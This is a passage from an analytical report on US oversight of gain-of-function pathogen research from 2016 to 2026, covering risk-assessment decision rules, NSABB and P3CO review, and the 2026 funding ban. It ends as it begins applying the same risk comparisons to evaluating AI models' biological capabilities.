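Part of the change came from a factual correction. Many people caught a related virus in the 2009 pandemic and now have some protection against the 1918 virus, so an accident with the 1918 virus would do less harm than Gryphon had first calculated. After the correction, the 1918 virus was no longer the riskiest pandemic strain. The rest of the change came from the choice of comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that work with a modified virus would cause 30 expected deaths over some period. That work seems relatively safe compared with work on a natural virus that would cause 100, but the same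 work is three times as risky as work on one that would cause 10, and 30 times as risky as work on one that would cause a single death.

NSABB noted that a high-risk comparison strain may obscure significant risks and a low-risk one may inflate them. Casagrande called any choice of comparison strain arbitrary unless it represented the riskiest research that policymakers would allow. That is too sweeping, because comparing a modified virus with its parent strain is a sensible way to find out how much risk the experiment adds. But judging whether the resulting risk is tolerable requires a ceiling. Gryphon's summaries used the 1918 virus as both a starting point and a ceiling, which made it hard to see how much risk an experiment would add to a milder strain.

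The episode also shows why a particular virus is a poor choice of risk limit. If the government had adopted the 1918 virus as its legal limit, the limit would have become stricter after 2009 because people had gained immunity, even though no official had decided to tighten it. A limit set in expected deaths would not change in this way, but to apply it, reviewers would need the absolute estimates that Gryphon considered its least reliable.

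### Four decision rules applied to one project

Selgelid compared several rules for making decisions under risk, using an imaginary H5N1 influenza project with invented numbers. The project might produce new control measures, such as a better vaccine, that would reduce deaths in a pandemic by 60 percent. It might also start a pandemic through an accident or an attack.

| Outcome | Chance without the project | Chance with the project | Deaths |
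|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic, no new control measures | 10% | 5% | 100 million |
| Natural pandemic, new control measures | 0 | 5% | 40 million |
| Laboratory pandemic, no new control measures | 0 | 0.6% | 100 million |
| Laboratory pandemic, new control measures | 0 | 0.4% | 40 million |
| Laboratory pandemic with a more dangerous virus, no new control measures | 0 | 0.06% | 2.5 billion |
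| Laboratory pandemic with a more dangerous virus, new control measures | 0 | 0.04% | 1 billion |
| No pandemic | 90% | 88.9% | 0 |

A decision-maker who follows the rule of *highest expected value* multiplies the deaths in each outcome by their probability, adds the results and chooses the option with the lower total:

> without the project: 0.1 × 100 million = 10 million expected deaths
>
> with the project: 5 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.16 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 9.66 million expected deaths

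Better control of natural pandemics saves 3 million expected lives, and laboratory pandemics cause 2.66 million expected deaths. The project therefore saves a net 340,000 expected lives, so the rule favors it. If laboratory pandemics were 13 percent more likely, the result would reverse. Selgelid considered the rule impractical for real projects because it requires the probability and value of every possible outcome, including an attack.

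Selgelid also objected to relying on averages, even if the estimates behind them were perfect. A player might roll a die once, paying $100,000 on a six and winning $20,001 on any other number. The player gains 83 cents on average, but almost anyone who would have to sell a house to pay the $100,000 should refuse. Someone rich enough to play thousands of times could rely on the average, but humanity cannot repeatedly risk 2.5 billion deaths.

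A defender of the rule can answer that deaths in an extreme disaster should count for more. In Selgelid's example, the project becomes the worse option if each death in a pandemic that kills at least a billion people counts as 1.18 deaths. The method of calculation stays the same, but the result now depends on a weight that the decision-maker must choose on ethical grounds.

Under a *fixed risk ceiling*, an agency rejects any project whose risk exceeds an agreed limit. Casagrande's benchmarks would work like this, and Selgelid discussed a related proposal by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to avoid an action only if the possible harm is catastrophic and its probability exceeds some minimum. The imaginary project, which has a 1.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic, would fail under a ceiling of 0.01 percent but pass under a ceiling of 2 percent.

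The main objection to a risk ceiling is that it ignores benefits, so the project would fail the stricter ceiling even if it were certain to prevent every natural pandemic. A ceiling for single projects also does not limit total risk, since 100 projects that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a pandemic have a combined chance of about 1 percent. Selgelid pointed out that refusing the project leaves a 10 percent chance of a natural pandemic, which also exceeds both ceilings. An agency can avoid this contradiction by counting only the risks it creates, but it then has to explain why a death it causes matters more than one it fails to prevent.

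The third rule is *precaution against the worst case*, which decision theorists call maximin. The decision-maker compares the worst possible result of each option and chooses the least bad. The worst result is 100 million deaths without the project and 2.5 billion with it, so a decision-maker following this rule rejects the project. An advantage of the rule is that it doesn't require probabilities, which nobody had.

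But ignoring probabilities can lead to absurd decisions. The rule would still reject the project if the worst result had a one-in-a-trillion chance and the research were sure to save millions of people. The rule's result also depends on which outcomes count as possible. Fouchier told NSABB in January that nothing gain-of-function research had produced so far was more dangerous than existing or emerging natural viruses. If nature could also produce the virus that kills 2.5 billion people, both options would have the same worst case and the rule would favor neither.

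Weaker forms of precaution avoid these problems but give less guidance. Selgelid cited the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which states that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective protection against serious damage. An agency could accept this principle and still fund the project with better safeguards.

The fourth approach imposes *ethical constraints* on who bears the risk. Selgelid took one version from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override that right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits each person exposed. For example, drivers may slightly endanger pedestrians without asking each one for consent, because nearly everyone gains from a system that allows driving.

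Whether the project satisfies this condition depends on who would receive the new control measures. Suppose that a fifth of the world's people would never get them, and that this group would suffer a fifth of the deaths in any pandemic where no one had them. The project would raise expected deaths in this group from 2 million to 2.7 million and lower them among everyone else from 8 million to about 7 million. Under Hansson's rule, the project is unacceptable in this form, even though it reduces total expected deaths. It might be acceptable if the sponsors guaranteed vaccines for everyone. At the January meeting, Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin Law School suggested funds for the most vulnerable people, and noted that strict liability would force decision-makers to consider the full costs. However, it is hard to see who could pay after a pandemic that killed billions.

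If the constraint were absolute, it would forbid almost any research with global risks, because some people will always benefit less than others or not at all. Selgelid preferred a softer version in which a project becomes more acceptable as its risks and benefits are shared more fairly. That seems right, but someone must then again weigh fairness against the number of lives saved.

Consent raises a similar problem. Nobody can ask several billion people for permission, so Selgelid proposed that policy should reflect the public's values and attitudes to risk, as expressed through democratic decisions. This is a reasonable substitute for consent within one country, but it does much less for people abroad, who would share the risk of a pandemic without having a vote in the United States.

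Selgelid did not choose one rule for all cases. Avoiding the worst case might deserve more weight when the stakes are high, and expected value more weight when they are low or when people can take the same gamble many times. For gain-of-function research, Selgelid proposed judging each study on eight dimensions:

- the importance of the research question
- the likelihood that the study will answer it and bring benefits that outweigh the risks
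- the effort to minimize risk, including the use of safer alternatives
- how manageable the remaining risk is
- the fair distribution of risks and benefits
- democratic decision-making
- the quality of the evidence
- international consultation and acceptance.

A study can do better or worse on each dimension, so studies fall along a spectrum from most to least acceptable. Selgelid told the board that policy responses could form a range too. That works for safety precautions, since an agency can require more of them for riskier studies. But funding is a yes-or-no decision, so the agency still has to decide at what point to refuse it.

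### What NSABB recommended in May 2016

NSABB set a threshold for additional oversight but did not express it in numbers. Its working group found that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need additional oversight, and that existing policies did not cover all of that research. For example, privately funded work could fall outside federal oversight. The working group also concluded that policy should adapt to new evidence, that both institutions and the federal government had to manage the risks, and that the issues were international. The full board unanimously approved the recommendations on 24 May with a few minor edits, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*.

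The board called the risky part "gain-of-function research of concern." To belong to it, a study had to be reasonably likely to produce a pathogen with both of these properties:

1. It is highly transmissible and probably capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people.
2. It is highly virulent and likely to cause significant illness or death in people.

The definition covered a series of experiments if it would eventually lead to such a pathogen, so researchers could not avoid review by splitting the work into smaller steps. NSABB expected that disease surveillance, studies of the properties of circulating pathogens, and vaccine development would generally fall outside the definition.

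The working group's first definition, in NSABB's *Working Paper on Gain of Function Studies* (2015), which the board discussed in January, treated resistance to control measures as a separate, third condition. Relman argued that this condition was irrelevant if a pathogen was already more transmissible, and Lipsitch called the definition too narrow because drugs and vaccines do not reach everyone. In May, the working group made control part of the first condition and stated that a pathogen could qualify even if countermeasures existed, as long as the world did not have enough of them. This answered Lipsitch's objection, which was partly that it is unfair to consider a virus under control when only rich countries can treat it.

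Before an agency could fund research of concern, a federal panel with varied expertise would review it. The proposal had to satisfy all eight of the following principles:

1. The research has scientific merit and is likely to have a high impact on its field.
2. The resulting pathogen could arise by natural processes.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible, equally effective and less risky method would answer the same scientific question.
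5. The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and securely, and respond quickly to accidents.
6. The researchers expect to share the results broadly and lawfully.
7. The form of funding allows continuing oversight.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

This was stricter in form than Selgelid's spectrum, because a project that failed one principle could not make up for it on the others. The working group said it had combined several decision rules. The definition of research of concern was a threshold, the third principle reflected expected value, and the requirements for safer methods and capable laboratories were precautionary. The group admitted that a strict calculation for the third principle was probably impossible.

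The board also thought that some studies, possibly including some research of concern, should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks. Its one example was a study combining features that would hardly ever occur together in nature, so the results would tell scientists little about natural threats. But the board declined to list banned experiments. Risks and benefits change as new diseases and treatments appear, and Joseph McDade, a board member, had warned in January that people would assume anything missing from a prescriptive list was acceptable. According to the NSABB meeting summary, the working group thought that research of concern could generally receive funding if agencies considered it properly and researchers conducted it appropriately.

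The other recommendations, mostly about institutions, included a public advisory body to examine how the policy was working, oversight of American research whoever funded it, and discussions with other countries. CIDRAP News noted that the advisory body would review policies but not individual experiments. The government later adopted only some of the recommendations.

### What the recommendations owed to the numbers

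The decision to concentrate on a small group of studies would probably have changed if Gryphon's ratios had been ten times higher or lower. NSABB treated increases of 5 to 10 times or more as substantial and regarded a doubling as within the uncertainty of the data. It would have been hard to exempt most gain-of-function research from extra review if nearly every modification had increased the risk a hundredfold, and the case for a new review process would have been much weaker if none had more than doubled it.

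The risk estimates also gave some support to the requirement that a pathogen have both dangerous properties. The 2014 funding pause had applied to experiments that might enhance either property. In January, Casagrande reported that a modified influenza virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain only if it combined high transmissibility with high lethality. But Gryphon had since revised the comparison with the 1918 virus that led to this conclusion. The working group could have reached the same definition by reasoning that a pathogen must both spread and kill to cause a catastrophe.

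The exemption for most vaccine work rested on findings from both the risk and benefit halves of the assessment. Gryphon had found a unique benefit in raising vaccine yields, and the working group did not think that improving the growth of weakened vaccine strains carried a significant risk. No one had to measure lives saved and lives lost on a common scale, because the large benefit and the small risk both favored the exemption. The proposal to collect data on laboratory accidents also came partly from the assessment, because of what Gryphon had been unable to calculate.

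Most of the eight principles could have been written without the assessment. Scientific merit, safe laboratories and ethical justification would be sensible requirements whatever the ratios were, and the government's 2013 rules already included a test of whether safer methods were available. The second principle, on natural origin, was added to the draft between January and May. It reflects a judgment that a virus is more worth studying if it might arise naturally, but an experiment can meet this condition and still be extremely risky.

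Even where Gryphon had numbers, the board did not always follow them closely. At the May meeting, Casagrande said the draft did not necessarily fit the relative risks Gryphon had found for one class of experiments. The board discussed other comments about its definition but, according to the NSABB summary, approved the report that afternoon with no recorded change in response to Casagrande's.

The board also did not set the benchmark that Casagrande had asked for. Philip Potter of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital had told the board in January that institutions would interpret words such as "highly," "significant" and "likely" differently, but all three remained in the definition. A numerical limit would have been hard to defend without reliable absolute estimates, and the board may have been right not to invent one. But under its third principle, reviewers had to decide whether each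 project's benefits justified its risks, using the same kinds of evidence that had been insufficient for the board to make that comparison itself.

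## From project-by-project review to prohibition, 2017–2026

Like NSABB before it, HHS left reviewers to make the hardest judgment in P3CO, whether benefits justify risks. From December 2017 the reviewers considered only four projects. In July 2026 the government replaced this system with a ban on federal funding for a whole category of research, but someone still has to weigh risks and benefits to decide what the category includes.

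### How P3CO worked

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) covered proposals "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Like NSABB, HHS required the pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. At least one of these properties had to result from enhancement. The framework excluded disease surveillance and vaccine production. It also excluded natural pathogens "regardless of their pandemic potential," which kept the distinction between natural and modified viruses that Casagrande had questioned.

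A proposal went through four stages:

1. Independent experts judged its scientific merit.
2. If the funding agency was considering the proposal and thought it met the definition, the agency referred it to HHS.
3. HHS convened a group with expertise in fields such as biosafety, biosecurity, law, ethics and public health. The group examined a risk–benefit analysis and a plan for reducing the risks, and applied eight criteria.
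4. The group recommended that the agency fund the project, fund it with changes, or refuse it. The agency then made the decision.

The group's recommendation did not bind the agency, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

The eight criteria were lightly edited versions of NSABB's principles. The third was that the benefits justify the risks, but HHS gave no scale for judging this and set no limit on acceptable risk. Because a project had to meet every criterion, failing the fourth, on safer alternatives, was enough to rule it out, and reviewers could in principle apply that criterion without putting a value on the benefits.

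The wording weakened the veto. It applied only if a safer, "equally efficacious" method could address "the same question," which applicants can define narrowly. Suppose a safer method would give an answer 90 percent as reliable at a hundredth of the risk. Most people would probably choose it, but under the literal wording its availability would not rule out the dangerous method. To reject the project, reviewers would have had to use the third criterion, which gave them no scale for weighing risks against benefits.

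Nothing HHS has published shows that P3CO reviewers used Gryphon's ratios the way Casagrande had demonstrated. The framework contains no ratios and does not mention Gryphon. It refers readers to NSABB's 2016 report for examples of what the definition covers, so Gryphon's work influenced P3CO mainly through the board's decision to focus on a narrow class of research. Individual reviewers may have consulted the numbers, but the public accounts of their reviews contain none.

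### Four projects

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the HHS agency that coordinated the reviews, lists all four projects in *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*.

| Year of referral | Subject | Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 influenza viruses | Acceptable with changes | Funded |
| 2018 | Transmission of avian influenza viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded |
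| 2019 | A network of influenza research centers | Part with enhanced pathogens not acceptable | Only the rest funded |
| 2024 | Not public; mainly work with enhanced pathogens | Part with enhanced pathogens not acceptable | Not funded |

Both projects from 2018 had passed peer review in 2013, but the funding pause then stopped their gain-of-function work. The P3CO group asked for changes that would increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and concluded that no safer method would answer the same questions equally well. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that paid for the work, released the money in 2019.

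The group therefore never approved a project as proposed, and it rejected the most dangerous part of each of the two later ones. This is some evidence that P3CO was not a rubber stamp. But four cases are too few to show what the group would and would not approve, especially as NIH had already funded the two accepted projects once.

The small number of referrals is harder to interpret. From December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins covered by dual use policies, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Most research on a dangerous pathogen does not make it more dangerous, so few of these projects would have met the P3CO definition. But the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it, and outsiders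 could not check the projects it did not refer.

Researchers probably dropped some risky experiments before referral. When a NIAID committee thought a proposal needed department-level review, it could let the researchers choose to go through the review, change or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. A scientist who faced months of delay had good reason to remove the experiment. P3CO may have prevented more research than the public record shows, because that record does not include withdrawn experiments.

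ASPR published the outcome of each review and a general explanation. Readers can look up the three funded projects in an NIH database, but the 2024 proposal remains confidential because NIAID did not fund it. ASPR's account does not describe the alternatives reviewers considered for the first two projects or how they valued the benefits. Later applicants could learn little from the earlier cases, so the process lost one of the main advantages of deciding case by case.

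### What the 2023 reviews criticized

In January 2023, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* found that the policy was unclear about how HHS reviewed and approved proposals. GAO wanted HHS to set a standard for "reasonably anticipated," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. The phrase determined which proposals anyone outside the funding agency would see. Without a standard, one official might refer a project with a 10 percent chance of producing an enhanced pathogen, while another might refer only projects likely to produce one.

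GAO also asked HHS to tell the public who took part in reviews, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. In December 2025, GAO reported that HHS had still not carried out these recommendations. Even earlier, GAO had recommended a single body to estimate the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, and the government had not created one either. P3CO reviewers looked at one project at a time, so even if they had judged each one perfectly, they would not have known the total risk from the approved projects.

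In February 2022, the government asked NSABB to evaluate P3CO and the separate policies on dual use research. NSABB (2023) concluded that the definition of an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen was too narrow, because it required the pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. COVID-19 had shown that a virus that kills a smaller share of those infected can still cause a disaster if it spreads very easily. The board also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work. Both the double requirement and the exemptions came from its own advice of 2016, before the pandemic.

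### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy covering both dual use research and enhanced pathogens. It would require special review for more studies but was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The government was responding to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan, China.

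People on both sides of the dispute mostly liked the new policy. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Lipsitch gave it an "A minus" for being clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but he complained that the public would still not get detailed information about the research under review. Gronvall, by then at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy's success would depend on how health officials interpreted it.

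According to Reason (2025), the policy left funding agencies such as NIH to decide which experiments needed the stricter review, but the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect, so officials had little chance to interpret it. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed OSTP to write a replacement with stronger enforcement and agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Some scientists welcomed the order, and Lipsitch gave it cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Others thought its wording was so broad that it could stop studies with low risks and high potential benefits.

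NIH began suspending projects that June. The order set an early September 2025 deadline for the new policy, but OSTP did not issue it until July 2026. Like the 2014 pause, the interim measure lasted far longer than planned.

### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research (DGOF), which it defines by two conditions. First, the research must seek, achieve or have "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes:

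- worsening the harm a biological agent causes
- disrupting useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to prevention or treatment, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

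Second, the research must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences." These include serious damage to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. One example is a surge in hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system. Harm from published information can also count.

Almost the same seven outcomes appear in P3CO, where they marked projects that deserved "extra care" in review. In 2017 they applied only to research that already met the narrow definition of an enhanced pathogen, but in 2026 they apply to any agent that can harm people, animals, plants, food supplies or equipment. Only the second condition keeps a great deal of routine microbiology outside the ban. P3CO reviewers were to take extra care with research that disrupted immunity "without clinical or agricultural justification," but the corresponding item in the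 2026 policy makes no exception for justified work.

A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists fear these organisms could threaten all life on Earth, while others think a ban is premature.

Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven outcomes, with the same serious consequences, is *potential* DGOF research, which agencies may fund after further review. The researcher must first attest in writing to whether a proposal falls into either class. If it might, the researcher and a review committee at the institution write an initial risk–benefit analysis. If an agency considers funding the project, the researcher and committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. A new independent body then reviews these documents, within 90 days if practicable, and makes a recommendation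 to the agency.

The P3CO group asked whether a project that would create an enhanced pathogen was worth the risk. The new independent body instead reviews potential DGOF research to make sure that it is *not* DGOF research. The plan for reducing risk must likewise include changes to the experiment that prevent any prohibited work. Better containment can make permitted experiments safer but is not supposed to make prohibited ones acceptable.

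Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must also check their privately funded research and report any DGOF or potential DGOF work each year. The government only encourages other institutions to follow similar rules, because a ban on private research would need a new law. The policy also bars federal funding for research in countries of concern or by institutions and individuals of concern abroad.

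Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves one of these countries, institutions or individuals. The exemption covers models and software, including their use to design new biological agents. The rules apply once a researcher proposes to make an agent designed this way. OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but the policy does not require the group to review any model or project. For federal funding purposes, the main control is therefore at the step from design to physical experiment. That is a sensible place to control accident risk, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone, but it does much less to control information risk.

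### How benefits count under the ban

The 2026 policy's definition of DGOF research mentions the benefits of medical countermeasures only in a footnote, which says that the potential benefit of research that contributes to them "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences." The policy does not explain how to do this, and it gives no unit of measurement, risk benchmark or rule for uncertain estimates.

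It is unclear what weighing benefits against risks can change. On one reading, a large enough benefit takes a project out of the prohibited category. The footnote's position supports this reading, since it qualifies the phrase about serious consequences, and so does the assurance elsewhere that the policy does not prohibit developing essential countermeasures. The ban would then contain a case-by-case test. On the other reading, benefits matter only for research that is already outside the ban. This fits the government's statement that research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks should not happen "in any circumstance," if one assumes that the benefits of DGOF research never outweigh its risks.

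The choice matters most for vaccine and drug research, where Gryphon found the clearest unique benefits. The footnote at least protects the uses with the best evidence. It omits surveillance, public health decisions and basic knowledge, which NSABB had also told Gryphon to study as benefits. P3CO's explicit exemption for high-yield vaccine strains is also gone. A researcher who wants to improve vaccine production now has to argue that the work falls outside the definition or that its benefits are large enough.

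The policy also contains no test for safer alternatives. The independent body will write its own criteria and could restore the test, but it is not required to. A project just outside the prohibited category could therefore receive funding even if a safer method would work equally well, which the earlier P3CO criteria did not allow.

The government cites no risk assessment for its claim that there are "clear cases" in which benefits do not outweigh risks. The claim may be correct for some experiments, but the broader evidence was still mixed six months before the policy appeared. Of eight experts GAO interviewed, seven thought gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge, and seven thought it could pose safety and security risks. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses. GAO had chosen the experts for their range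 of views, so the split does not measure opinion in the field, but it shows that experts still disagreed about the benefits ten years after the Gryphon assessment.

### Weighing each project or prohibiting a category

Supporters of the ban argue that the government should not pay for research that endangers the people who fund it. In HHS's announcement, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, described the change as replacing "weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards." The department also argued that rules should depend on the possible consequences of research rather than on a limited list of pathogens. This is a good argument against lists, which leave out new threats, but it doesn't justify a ban, because reviewers can also consider consequences case by case.

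A ban has the advantage that, if its boundary is clear, scientists can tell in advance what they may do. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Critics mainly complain that the standard is unclear. The American Society for Microbiology called the distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF research ambiguous (ASM, 2026). In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Reardon (2026) quoted Lipsitch, now at Stanford University, as saying that the "error bars" for how officials might apply the policy ran from "too permissive to too restrictive."

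The policy's text supports them. Research has the *potential* for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood," even without high confidence. The policy prohibits research that has a "substantial risk" of the outcome but does not define that phrase. If one reviewer sets the threshold at a 5 percent chance and another at 30 percent, they will disagree about whether each project in between is eligible for funding. P3CO had a similar problem with "reasonably anticipated," but a positive answer there led to a review of the project, not automatic refusal.

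According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of Reardon's article, Gronvall raised the more basic difficulty that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. The policy requires scientists to stop at once and report within 24 hours if their work may have become DGOF research. This is a sensible safety rule, but scientists who fail to recognize and report an unexpected result can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life sciences grants for up to five years.

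These penalties will affect how people classify doubtful projects. A researcher who reports a harmless experiment as potential DGOF research faces extra paperwork and a delay of several months, but one who wrongly fails to report can lose a career's worth of funding. Careful scientists will therefore report too much or avoid the subject, and some useful research will stop although no one prohibited it. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, did not want scientists to worry more about the consequences of doing research than about its public health benefits. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Segal proposed investing in safer facilities and training instead.

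The harm from errors also depends on how broad the category is. A ban stops every worthwhile project in the category, while reviewers stop only some of them but let some unacceptable projects through. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of unacceptable projects and wrongly reject 10 percent of worthwhile ones (these numbers are invented). The table shows the results for three categories of 100 projects each.

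| Unacceptable projects | Worthwhile projects stopped by a ban | Worthwhile projects stopped by review | Unacceptable projects that pass review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 90 | 10 | 1 | 18 |

In the first category, a ban blocks about 86 more worthwhile projects than review does for each additional unacceptable project it stops. It does more good than review only if one unacceptable project would do more harm than those 86 would do good. The threshold falls to 4.5 worthwhile projects in the second category and to half a project in the third. A ban is thus easiest to defend for a narrow category in which almost every project is unacceptable.

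In gain-of-function research, a single disaster could outweigh even 86 useful projects. Someone who accepts the expected death tolls that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated in 2014 could reasonably support a fairly broad ban, while someone who accepts Fouchier's accident rates would see little reason for one. So whoever draws the boundary of a categorical rule still has to make an assumption about the missing absolute risk estimates, once for all projects instead of separately for each.

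The projects NIH suspended under the 2025 order suggest that officials drew the boundary broadly. About half of the 40 projects still on hold in July 2026 involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without working directly with the viruses. The argument that the suspensions were temporary, and that stopping too much research was safer than stopping too little, was more persuasive in the first few months than after a year.

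Wrongly stopping a project is also easier to correct than wrongly allowing one, because officials can restart the project but cannot recall a virus that has escaped. This favors caution, though the harm from delay can also be irreversible if a treatment arrives after an epidemic instead of before it. The policy allows a faster review, normally within 30 days, for research that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security, provided its potential benefits exceed its risks. But the emergency exception applies only after an emergency is declared, which is too late for research meant to prepare for one. Gronvall accused the administration of betting that it would not face a major infectious disease during its term.

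Both systems leave room for abuse. Under P3CO, an agency could avoid outside review of a project it wanted to fund by not referring it. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer be able to evaluate their own work. He also promised independent assessments of projects that might make biological agents more harmful in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026).

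The new rules make concealment harder. Researchers sign their classifications, institutions certify them, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of negative answers each year. The body's members must have no conflicts of interest, the government must publish their names, and the body must report each year on its recommendations. These are real improvements on P3CO. GAO could not persuade HHS to describe the reviewers under that policy. But the funding agencies set up the new body, decide which projects to send to it and make the final funding decisions. According to Reason, fully independent oversight would require an act of Congress. In March 2025, members of both houses introduced bills to create an independent board.

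Officials who dislike a field can also abuse a broad ban by classifying the field's projects as dangerous. Gronvall believed that the policy was "intended to put a chill on" infectious disease research in general. ASPR denies any intention to impede basic or applied research, and neither the vague wording nor the suspension of tuberculosis projects proves bad faith. But an official who wants to refuse a project now only has to classify it as DGOF research, whereas under P3CO the official had to find a criterion it failed. Publishing the reasons for each classification would be the best protection, but the policy requires only an annual public report on the independent body's recommendations, with sensitive information left out.

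### The position in December 2026

The ban on DGOF funding applied from the start, but the system for approving potential DGOF research did not yet exist. If the deadlines are counted from 20 July, agencies had until 18 October to establish the independent body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees. Some accounts count from the release on 28 July, which makes each deadline eight days later.

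According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects would stay on hold until agencies had issued guidance and the review system was in place. Both autumn deadlines had passed by early December on either count, but neither the guidance nor the names of the body's members appear to have become public. In August, NIH published a draft biosafety policy for all research with biohazards and invited comments until 19 October (NIH, 2026). The draft would replace NIH's older guidelines on genetic engineering, but it does not define DGOF research or explain how to weigh its benefits.

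Until the independent body starts work, researchers cannot show that a suspended project is potential DGOF research that agencies may fund. In practice, the government is treating the two classes alike. No one can yet tell how the body will interpret "substantial risk," whether it will ask about safer alternatives, or how large a medical benefit must be to affect its decision.

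## Applying the same comparisons to an AI model

The July 2026 policy largely exempts research done only on computers, so it doesn't cover most AI models. This fits the earlier debate, in which computer modeling counted as a safer alternative to gain-of-function experiments because it carries only information risk. But a general AI model can also explain an experiment to a beginner and work out why an attempt failed, so its information risk may be considerable. Casagrande (2016) compared modified viruses with unmodified ones, and gain-of-function research with its alternatives. Both comparisons make sense for an AI model once assessors have defined what they are assessing.

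### What to assess

A gain-of-function proposal names a pathogen, a laboratory and a question, so reviewers can judge whether that laboratory can contain that pathogen. A general AI model has no single purpose or place. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported five cases of scientists using its model Claude for risky biology, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. Other people use Claude to write software or letters, and a verdict on the model as a whole would have to cover them too. In principle, an assessor could add up all the uses:

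> net benefit = sum over all uses of (number of attempts × change in the chance of success × value of a success)

An attack counts as a use whose success has a negative value. The sum for one experiment covers a few uses, and the applicant can describe most of them. Nobody can list a general model's uses in advance, and a very rare one could outweigh all the others.

The same model can also come with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an independent evaluation of several versions of the same underlying model before OpenAI released it in November 2026. One version had no biological safeguards, while others had all the safeguards that ordinary users would encounter. Companies can also change safeguards after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology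 blocks by about 85 percent in August 2026 because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though it still barred dual-use work such as virology. An assessment from July would not describe what a biologist could get from the model in September. The nearest equivalent to an experiment is therefore a model with a particular set of safeguards, available to a particular group of people for a stated period.

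Assessors also have to decide what to test an AI model for. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting from the long debate over dangerous biological research. It takes categories of dual-use research that biologists had already identified and gives examples of what an AI model might do in each. It calls for developers to test for these capabilities before releasing a model, beginning with any that could contribute to a pandemic or a similar disaster among animals or plants. Inglesby, who had commented on Gryphon's results in 2016, was a co-author.

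Pannu and colleagues advised against testing for particular pathogens or attack scenarios. Lists of pathogens omit new threats, and they thought it futile to predict exactly how a future terrorist would misuse biology. The US government's 2026 policy similarly moved from lists to outcomes. Pannu and colleagues conceded that lists are easy to follow. The capability approach is harder to follow because a model's ability at a task is a matter of degree, so assessors must decide what to compare it with and how much better it has to be.

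### A baseline that moves

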